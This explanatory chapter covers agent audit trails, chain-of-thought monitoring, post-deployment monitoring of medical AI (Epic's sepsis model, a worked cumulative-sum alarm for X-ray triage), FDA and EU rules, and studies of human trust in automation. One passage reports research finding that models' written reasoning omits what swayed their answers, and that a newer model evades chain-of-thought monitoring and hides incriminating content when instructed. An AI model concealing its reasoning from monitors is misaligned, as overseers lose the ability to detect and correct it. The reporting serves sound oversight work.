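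*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents. It notes that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, none of which can make an agent reliable and secure alone. It also treats agents that work together, and supply chains, as areas where research is still under way. The airline's contract should therefore oblige the payment company to keep its part of the trace for an agreed period and hand it over when something goes wrong, because a trace with one company's steps missing may be useless.

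### What happened and why

With these records, the airline can establish what its agent did, but it may still not know why the agent dropped the currency. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* claims that a record of a robot's internal ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that applies explicit rules, because the record would show which rule it applied. But a record of a neural network's internal state would be of little use to an investigator who can't interpret it.

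Many language models now write out intermediate steps, which developers call the chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text in much the same way as the answer, and nothing guarantees that the text describes what determined the answer, even though it looks like the missing explanation.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Those models are old now, and mentioning a hint is a narrow test, but the result shows that a fluent chain of thought can leave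 out something that decided the answer.

Written reasoning can still help people spot trouble, even if it is incomplete. Developers use the term "monitorability" for how well someone reading the text can detect what the model is doing. Monitorability may be getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, stated that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

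OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company found no evidence of hidden reasoning disguised as ordinary text. The results therefore don't show that Astra's written reasoning misleads people in everyday use, but they weaken the case for treating it as a dependable record. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models beyond reading the chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

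A deployer should keep the written reasoning where the provider makes it available, and check it against other evidence, roughly as an accident investigator does with testimony. If the refund agent wrote "the amount is in euros" just before step 3, that is a good lead, but the airline can conclude very little if the agent wrote nothing about the currency.

Experiments are better evidence of causes. Using the original inputs, settings and model version, the airline can rerun the refund task without issuing any refunds, 20 times with the database's reply unchanged and 20 times with the currency spelled out as "Swedish kronor". If the agent drops the currency in 12 of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, the abbreviation was probably part of the cause, even if the agent gave a different reason. The hospital can test the missed X-ray in the same way. Both tests require the old model version,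 so if the model runs on a provider's servers, the airline or hospital needs to ask how long the provider will keep that version.

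## Monitoring the system in service

A log lets the hospital work out what went wrong with one X-ray. Somebody has to keep measuring the system in use to find out whether misses are becoming more common. The hypothetical X-ray system's 90% sensitivity comes from a test before release. Since then, the hospital may have bought a new machine, started X-raying more elderly patients or changed the software that crops the images. Any of these changes could lower the sensitivity without producing an error message.

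The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices that contain AI. *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), an FDA request for public comment, notes that developers test many of these devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks. Such tests give a baseline, but they are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in a hospital change. Test results can also fail to carry over to a hospital on the first day of use, before conditions change.

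### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a few hours' delay in treatment can matter. Epic, which makes electronic health records, built a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model (a test by outsiders on patients the developer hadn't used) in JAMA Internal Medicine. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

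Epic had reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the standard measure of how well a classifier ranks patients. In Michigan it scored 0.63, where guessing would have scored 0.5. At the alert threshold Wong and his colleagues examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the alerts before they use them. But moving the alert threshold can only reduce misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse. The 0.63 measures how well the model ranks patients, which the threshold doesn't affect. Epic has since reworked the model, so these figures describe an earlier version. Still, hospitals had adopted the model widely before anyone independent published figures this detailed on its performance.

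### What NIST heard from practitioners

Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the state of monitoring for NIST, which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 people, and read 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted passages from the papers and workshop notes into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column are invented.

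| Category | What it measures | For the X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Sensitivity on confirmed cases |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | How long results take, and how often the server is down |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often radiologists dismiss a flag |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Whether the model file still matches its hash |
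| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Whether anyone uses it on children, outside its approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether some patients wait longer in every hospital that uses it |

The categories are useful mainly as a reminder that an accurate system can still fail. For example, a system whose server is down every Sunday may still have 90% sensitivity on the images it processes.

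The most general gap Rao and colleagues report is a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods. They also found few good ways for organisations to share incidents, and too little research on how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour. Functionality was difficult to monitor because ground truth (correct answers established independently of the system) was missing, baselines were unclear, and drift was hard to detect. Drift is a change over time in the data or the system that makes earlier test results a poor guide to current performance. One attendee said it was unclear what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly.

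These findings describe people's concerns and don't measure how often monitoring fails. At the largest workshop, about 84 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, so the daily problems of hospitals may have received too little attention. Rao and colleagues were also thinking mainly of generative AI, but the problems they list under functionality also arise when a hospital uses an image classifier.

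### Choosing the measure and getting the answers

The hospital first has to choose what to measure, and the choice can change the verdict on the model. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, scored the Epic model in three ways. When they counted every prediction made during a hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a sign that someone already suspects an infection. A hospital that monitored the first figure would largely be measuring how well the model follows what its doctors already suspect.

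The obvious measures for the X-ray system are those in the developer's claim, sensitivity and a limit on false flags. Measuring sensitivity requires ground truth. A radiologist reads every chest X-ray by the end of the day, so the hospital has an answer within hours, though it comes from one person who has seen the system's flag. Ground truth takes much longer to get in cancer screening. In 2025 Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine on more than 460,000 women in Germany's breast-screening programme. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't. Estimating how many cancers they missed means waiting for those that appear between screenings, which can take two years.

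### An alarm for the X-ray system

Suppose the hospital wants to know if sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. If it calculated sensitivity monthly, a fall on the second of the month would go unnoticed for four weeks. But if it calculated sensitivity daily, with ten collapsed lungs a day, the figure would jump between 70% and 100% by chance.

A cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed for factory inspection in 1954, avoids both problems by adding up the evidence case by case. A miss is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90% (20% against 10%), so each missed positive adds ln 2, or 0.693, to a running total. A catch is 8/9 as likely, so each caught positive adds ln(8/9), or −0.118. The total is never allowed to fall below zero. Otherwise, a good year would build up a large negative total, and if sensitivity later fell, the extra misses would have to cancel all of it before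 anybody noticed.

| Confirmed positive | Result | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | −0.118 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.693 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Caught | −0.118 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Caught | −0.118 | 0.46 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.15 |
| 6 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.84 |
| 7 | Caught | −0.118 | 1.73 |

About six catches cancel one miss. At 90% sensitivity, the system makes nine catches for every miss, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 80%, it makes only four, so the total climbs.

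If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 4, the delay can be estimated from the average rise per case. At 80% sensitivity, five cases contain on average one miss and four catches, which raise the total by 0.222, or 0.0444 per case. At that rate, the total would reach 4 after 90 cases. A fuller calculation gives an average of about 75, because the total can't fall below zero and this cancels some of the early decreases. With ten collapsed lungs a day, the hospital would learn of the fall in sensitivity in seven or eight days.

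False alarms come from unlucky runs of misses while sensitivity is still 90%. The total then falls by 0.0367 per case on average, and a common approximation for the number of confirmed positives between false alarms is

(e⁴ − 4 − 1) / 0.0367 ≈ 1,350.

This formula assumes that the total lands exactly on 4, but a miss usually carries it a little past, which has the same effect as raising the threshold slightly. With this correction, false alarms occur about once every 1,900 positives, or roughly twice a year.

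A different threshold changes both numbers. These figures include the same correction:

| Threshold | Positives needed to detect a fall to 80% | Time | Positives between false alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 53 | 5 days | About 620 | 2 months |
| 4 | About 75 | 7 to 8 days | About 1,900 | 6 months |
| 5 | About 97 | 10 days | About 5,300 | 17 months |

At 80% sensitivity, the system misses one more collapsed lung a day than it did at 90%. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 therefore means missing about two more collapsed lungs each time sensitivity really falls, but it removes nearly two thirds of the false alarms. The change seems worthwhile if every alarm takes a specialist a day to investigate, but not if it takes ten minutes.

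The alarm reacts faster to larger falls. If new cropping software cut sensitivity to 50%, the total would reach 4 after about 15 positives. A fall to 85% would take around 200 positives to detect, or nearly three weeks. The baseline also has to be right, because if sensitivity in this hospital was only 85% from the start, the alarm will go off within weeks even though nothing has changed.

Delays in confirming diagnoses do far more harm than a badly chosen threshold. If the hospital had to wait 30 days for each confirmed diagnosis, the alarm would come after 37 or 38 days instead of seven or eight, and the system would have missed about 37 more lungs by then. Lowering the threshold to 3 would bring the alarm forward by two days.

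NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the Rao survey, lists the right monitoring frequency among the open questions. A cumulative sum answers part of that question because it updates whenever a confirmed case arrives. Someone still has to decide how often to check what it doesn't cover, such as whether radiologists use the system as intended.

### Who responds, and when the system goes off

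An alarm is useful only if somebody has the time and authority to act on it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, urges buyers of AI devices to settle how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Buyers should do this before the system goes live, because once staff have organised their work around it, anyone who wants to switch it off will have to argue with the people it helps.

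Switching off is not always the safest response. At 80% sensitivity, the X-ray system still moves eight of the day's ten collapsed lungs to the front of the queue, and without it all ten would wait their turn. The main danger is that radiologists treat unflagged images as safe. If the same system sent unflagged patients home without a human reading, however, 80% would mean sending home two patients a day with a collapsed lung, and the hospital should stop using it immediately. For the triage system, the plan might look like this:

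| What happens | Who acts | What changes in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The total reaches 4 | The imaging physicist checks data, settings and versions within one working day | Radiologists read unflagged chest X-rays within two hours |
| No explanation after three days | The head of radiology restricts the system to scanners whose results still look normal | Other images go back to order of arrival |
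| Results appear against the wrong patient | Anyone on duty switches the system off | All images go back to order of arrival |

The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its alerts from the Epic model in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms. According to a separate study by Wong's group, alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

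### Watching the system when the answers are late or missing

When ground truth arrives late, a hospital can monitor other quantities that tend to change when performance does, although all of them can mislead in different ways.

The inputs are the easiest to watch. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, articles and blog posts, describes three kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example when a new scanner produces brighter images. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to the right answer, as when radiologists agree to report very small collapses that they used to ignore. Label drift is a shift in the model's predictions, such as a rise in the share of images it flags. According to the review, engineers use data drift and label drift as stand-ins for performance because they can measure both without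 knowing the right answers.

A test for data drift can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The X-ray system reads about 15,000 images a month. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, a change of less than four months in the average age is statistically significant in a sample that large, but very unlikely to matter. Even a large shift may do little harm. In a 2024 Nature Communications paper, Ali Kore and colleagues found that chest X-rays clearly changed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but their classifier's overall performance did not. Concept drift causes the opposite error. The images look the same as last year, so the test finds nothing, but more of the system's answers are wrong.

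Counting flags is also a slow way to detect a fall in sensitivity. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the system raises 32 or 33 flags a day instead of 33 or 34. Chance alone moves the daily count by five or six in either direction, so it would take about six months of counting to notice the fall reliably, compared with about a week with ground truth.

A monitoring system could also track the model's confidence. If the average score drifts towards the threshold, the new images may differ from those in the training data. But a model can be confident and wrong. If it has learned to rely on chest drains, it may give a low score to a patient who has the condition but no drain, and that score would look the same as a confident, correct negative.

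Disagreement between the system and the radiologist is closer to ground truth, and most hospitals would use it in practice. But radiologists' judgements depend on what the system shows them. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 80%, so the system misses two of ten collapsed lungs a day. The radiologists have stopped looking closely at unflagged images and find only one of the two. The hospital's records then show nine collapsed lungs, of which the system caught eight, and the measured sensitivity is 89%. The cumulative sum stays near zero because the radiologists' missed cases hide the system's decline.

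Random audits can expose this. A second radiologist, who can't see the flag or the original report, rereads a random sample of images. But misses are rare. At 90% sensitivity, only one of the 466 or so unflagged images each day shows a collapsed lung. An auditor who rereads 100 of them a day will find a miss every four or five days, or every two or three days if sensitivity falls to 80%. Detecting such a drop is therefore slow and takes a lot of reading. The hospital could sample more heavily from images that scored just below the threshold, and correct for this in the calculation, but the auditor would then see fewer of the images on which the model was confidently wrong.

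For the X-ray system, it would be sensible to run the cumulative sum on the radiologists' findings and use a small blind audit to check that those findings are still reliable. Input drift is better used as a reason to investigate than as a judgement on the system's performance. If the images from one scanner change overnight, the physicist should check that scanner, regardless of the cumulative sum.

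### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on AI Consult, an assistant that runs on a language model. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, where red means a possible serious error. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians saw the signals, while for others the software ran without showing them. The researchers could then compare how often each group ended a visit with a red signal unresolved.

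Independent physicians rated a random sample of the visits, which is the kind of audit described above. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

The result depended on monitoring how people used the tool. At first, clinicians who could see the tool's signals left red ones unresolved in about 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as those who couldn't see them. Penda then trained staff, appointed colleagues to encourage use and gave clinicians feedback on their own figures, and the share fell to about 20%. If Korom and his colleagues had tracked only whether the software's advice was correct, they could have concluded that it worked well even if clinicians were ignoring it.

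OpenAI supplied the model and co-wrote the paper. The physicians judged written records, and patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The study lasted only a few months, so it is much better evidence about ignored alarms than about drift.

### How monitoring goes wrong

The radiologists changed the data when they stopped checking unflagged images, and users can also change it by acting on alerts. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis. The alert then counts as a false alarm, so the model looks less accurate when doctors respond well. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk, which is how the pneumonia model came to misjudge people with asthma. One remedy is to record the treatment alongside the alert and analyse treated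 patients separately, though this doesn't show what would have happened to them without treatment. Withholding some alerts at random would show this, but few hospitals would do that with sepsis.

An average can hide poor performance in one group of patients. Suppose an update raises the X-ray system's sensitivity from 96% to 99% for patients with a chest drain and lowers it from 66% to 54% for untreated patients, who have no drain. Four in five patients have a drain, so overall sensitivity stays at exactly 90%. An alarm on the total won't detect the change, even though the system now misses almost half of the untreated patients. The hospital needs a separate cumulative sum for this group, with its own baseline, and at two such patients a day it will take weeks to react. For a group that appears only twice a month, any alarm would come too late to be useful, so the hospital has to rely on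 the developer's tests or read those patients' images first, whether or not the system flags them.

Staff will soon learn to dismiss alarms if too many are false. A hospital with 40 AI tools and six alarms on each has 240 alarms. If each goes off falsely twice a year, staff face 480 false alarms a year, more than one a day. Users can tire of requests for feedback too. An attendee at one of the NIST workshops predicted that people will ignore pop-up surveys or that only the unhappy will answer. It's probably better to put a few alarms on the measures that someone would act on, set their thresholds high, and review the other measures once a month.

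The monitor can also fail. If the link between the radiologists' reports and the monitoring software breaks, no confirmed positives arrive, so the total stops changing, which looks reassuring. The hospital can guard against this by treating any day with no confirmed positives as a fault. With ten collapsed lungs a day on average, such a day would happen by chance about once in 60 years, so it almost certainly means that the data has stopped arriving. Staff can also enter a batch of invented misses every month to check that the alarm goes off and reaches the right person.

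A subtler fault occurs when somebody replaces the model without resetting the running total. The total then mixes results from two versions, and a run of misses by the old one can trigger an alarm about the new one. The hospital should restart the total at zero with each update and set the baseline from the new version's test results.

### The FDA's position

The FDA's rules for planned updates are more developed than its advice on monitoring. Ordinarily, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device needs a new authorisation. This works very badly for a model that its developer retrains every few months, so the agency introduced the predetermined change control plan. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024), the FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024. The current version,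 FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

Under this guidance, the manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For the X-ray system, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version catches at least 85% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, including those from patients without a drain. Extending the system to children would fall outside the plan. This arrangement works well for changes the developer chooses to make, but it does much less about unplanned changes in the hospital.

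In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It recommends how and when manufacturers should explain, in their applications, how they will monitor performance after release (24x7, *FDA issues draft guidance for AI enabled devices*). The draft was on the FDA's B-list of lower-priority guidance in fiscal 2026. The agency has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

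The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device's release in return for relying more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency asks for views on devices whose outputs vary and whose uses are hard to list. The paper is not guidance and sets no requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may also have to monitor the underlying foundation model, which another company often owns and updates. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

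The trade has some merit, since no test before release can cover everything people will ask of a generative system. But it relies on monitoring that mostly doesn't exist yet. In December 2026 ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a system for tracking how AI devices perform in American hospitals. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from volunteer hospitals and publish the results in an online tool. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so a full year's results are unlikely before 2028 unless hospitals supply existing data. An ECRI vice president says hospitals report having no consistent way to know whether their AI tools are performing as intended.

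### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks, and to include a plan for it in the technical documentation. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

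Article 72 doesn't prescribe a measure, a threshold or a time limit for detecting a fall in performance. A provider could therefore formally comply by tracking an annual average across all its hospitals, which would hide poor performance in patients without a drain and at the hospital with the faulty scanner. Makers of medical devices already have to monitor their products under separate EU rules, and the article lets them build the AI requirements into that existing system. Like the logging duties, it will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

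Much of the data belongs to the hospital, which sees the patients and knows the diagnoses, so Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and to pass on relevant information. If a hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. Suspending the system at night will be difficult unless the hospital has already decided who is allowed to switch it off.

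## Showing users the record and checking that their trust fits it

A hospital might monitor its X-ray system and know that it still catches 90% of collapsed lungs, while the radiologists mostly know what they have seen on their own screens. Their trust may depend on that experience, the figures the hospital gives them, the system's explanations, or something unrelated to how well the system works.

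### How a working system can look broken

Even when the system performs as it did in testing, only about 9 of its 33 or 34 daily flags (27%) are right. A radiologist who has heard "90%" and expects nine flags in ten to be right will reasonably think something has gone wrong.

The system flags 90% of collapsed lungs, but the share of its flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the condition is. In an emergency department where 50 of every 500 images show a collapsed lung, the same system would raise 45 correct flags and 22 or 23 false ones, so about two thirds would be correct. A radiologist who worked in both places would probably think the emergency department had a better system.

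False flags also come in runs. If each flag has a 73% chance of being false, the chance that the next ten are all false is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. With more than 30 flags a day, a run of ten or more will start two or three times a week. Misses are more dangerous but much harder to notice, because a radiologist discovers one only by finding a collapsed lung on an image without a flag. The errors staff see are therefore mostly false flags.

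The hospital can prepare staff for this with a short notice before the system goes live:

> On a typical day the system flags 33 or 34 of our 500 chest X-rays. About 9 of those patients have a collapsed lung, and the other 24 or 25 flags are false. The system also misses about one collapsed lung a day, so an image without a flag still needs a full reading. Ten false flags in a row will happen two or three times a week and don't mean the system is broken. Please report every collapsed lung you find on an unflagged image.

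It may also help to tell users why flags that are usually wrong are still worth checking. A flagged image is about 13 times as likely as the average image to show a collapsed lung, and about 125 times as likely as an unflagged one.

The notice uses counts because doctors reason better with them than with percentages. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors problems of this kind. They reasoned correctly on about 10% of the problems with percentages and 46% of those with counts. Even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, so staff probably also need to work through a day's worth of real flags with somebody who knows the results.

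### What the meta-analyses found

The notice will help only if information about performance affects people's trust. Several meta-analyses have examined which factors correlate with trust.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) drew on 30 studies that compared groups and 16 that reported correlations. Across all factors, the average difference in trust between groups was 0.48 standard deviations, and the average correlation with trust was 0.34. The correlation was 0.41 for characteristics of the automation and 0.16 for characteristics of the person using it. The characteristics of the automation include design features as well as reliability, so 0.41 is not the correlation between reliability and trust.

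Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 65 articles on AI. They found that reliability predicts trust, but so does anthropomorphism, which is how human a system seems, and they point out that some of the factors have no bearing on performance. They suggest that designers could use the findings to build systems that "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require". This should worry hospitals a little, since a supplier could raise staff's trust in an X-ray system by giving it a name and a pleasant voice, without making it any better at detecting collapsed lungs.

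In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the text, and "weak" fits the scale they cite. Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Among 100 users whose systems are more explainable than the median, about 50 would have above-median trust if there were no correlation, about 56 with a correlation of 0.196, and about 63 with a correlation of 0.41.

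The two correlations come from different studies of different machines, so they can't support a claim as precise as "reliability matters twice as much as explanation."

The studies in the explainability analysis also disagree with each other. Atf and Lewis report that chance does not account for about 78% of the variation between results. Their estimate of the spread in true correlations implies a range from about zero in some settings to nearly 0.4 in others. The narrow confidence interval describes only the average, so a hospital buying one explanation tool for one group of doctors could get almost any result in the wider range. The selection of studies is also a little odd, because Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative work that reported no statistics, but they count 30 of the 90 studies as having measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation.

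A more basic problem with using these results is that most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and a higher score is an improvement only if trust was too low before. An explanation that makes people trust a bad system would also strengthen the correlation.

Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't solve this. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated a system of their own choice. Users trusted their system more when they thought it was accurate and when they felt they understood it, and the link with perceived accuracy was somewhat stronger (standardised coefficients of 0.49 and 0.39). Those who trusted their system more were also more likely to say that their trust matched its performance (0.63), but a user who trusted a bad system completely might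 well say the same. Rehman acknowledges that the survey measures perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration.

### What people do after they see an error

Experiments can better test whether users' trust fits a system, because the experimenter knows how good the system is. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated milk-pasteurising plant, by hand or with automatic controllers, and introduced faults. Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually over later runs. Participants' use of the automation seemed to depend on how their trust in it compared with their confidence in their own manual control. A radiologist who is very sure of her own reading may therefore ignore a system she trusts quite a lot.

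Lee and Moray's model predicted trust in each run from trust in the previous run and from the plant's performance and faults in both. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted it for combat pilots. They explain that it looks only one run back because adding results from two or three runs earlier did not improve its fit. Older faults still have some influence because they affected trust in the previous run, but recent ones count for more. If radiologists behave the same way, their trust on Thursday morning will depend a good deal on Wednesday's flags, which are a poor sample of what the system can do.

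*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known study of people abandoning a machine after it errs. In its first experiment, 361 participants played an admissions officer and forecast how well real MBA students had done. Before the main task, one group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the students' true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and learned the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's next ten forecasts or on their own, at a dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

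People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. This held across five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In one experiment, the alternative was another person's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain the effect. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

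Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Their participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. If so, users of the X-ray system would probably lose trust in it, because they see two dozen errors a day.

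Giving people some control over a system's output might reduce disuse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A hospital, for example, could let radiologists move a flagged image down the queue. But this control also leads people to accept more of the system's output, whether or not it is correct.

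Asking users to correct the system may lower their trust in it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment with about 150 people who watched a system detect objects in images. Those who corrected its mistakes trusted it less than those who only watched, and whether the system got better, got worse or stayed the same had no detectable effect on trust. A newer experiment, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), again found that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy regardless of whether the system improved, but only on tasks with an objectively correct answer. Finding a collapsed lung is such a task, so the notice's request that staff report every one the system misses might lower their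 trust somewhat. The hospital should still ask for those reports because it needs them for monitoring, but it should also show staff how many collapsed lungs the system caught.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether people rely on the accuracy a developer reports for a model or the accuracy they observe. In their first experiment, 1,994 participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. Participants made each prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. The researchers told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, and gave the rest no figure. All participants saw the same model predictions. After 20 dates, they were shown their own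 score and told that the model had got 80% right.

Participants who were told the model had a higher accuracy followed it more often and said they trusted it more. This effect shrank but persisted after they saw the model be right 80% of the time. In later experiments, the stated accuracy still mattered when the model had been right every time, but had at most a very small effect when it had been right only 55% of the time. Observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the stated accuracy, and people seemed to judge the model partly by whether it had done better than they had.

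The stakes were low, at most ten cents per correct answer, and Yin and colleagues warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that if a radiologist sees that about 27% of the X-ray system's flags are right and takes that as its accuracy, she may stop paying attention to the official 90% figure altogether. The hospital therefore has good reason to tell her the 27% figure first, so that her experience confirms it.

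This seems to conflict with the feedback experiments, where changes in accuracy had no detectable effect on trust. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues showed people the score, while people in the other experiments had to notice the change themselves.

### Explanations make people agree more

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad. Earlier experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI they used was much better at the task than the participants, and would have done better alone than with them. So anything that made participants agree with the AI more often would have looked like an improvement.

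Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Every assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the AI.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

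Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could see those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that noticing them taught participants to be more careful.

People also overrated the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by an expert called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but their decisions were not significantly better. A hospital that chose between two versions of the X-ray system by asking its radiologists which was more helpful could easily pay extra for one that didn't improve their decisions.

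An explanation can raise users' trust even when it makes no sense. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Highlighting the words the model relied on raised trust roughly as much as telling people that the model was about 87% accurate. Highlighting random words also raised trust significantly.

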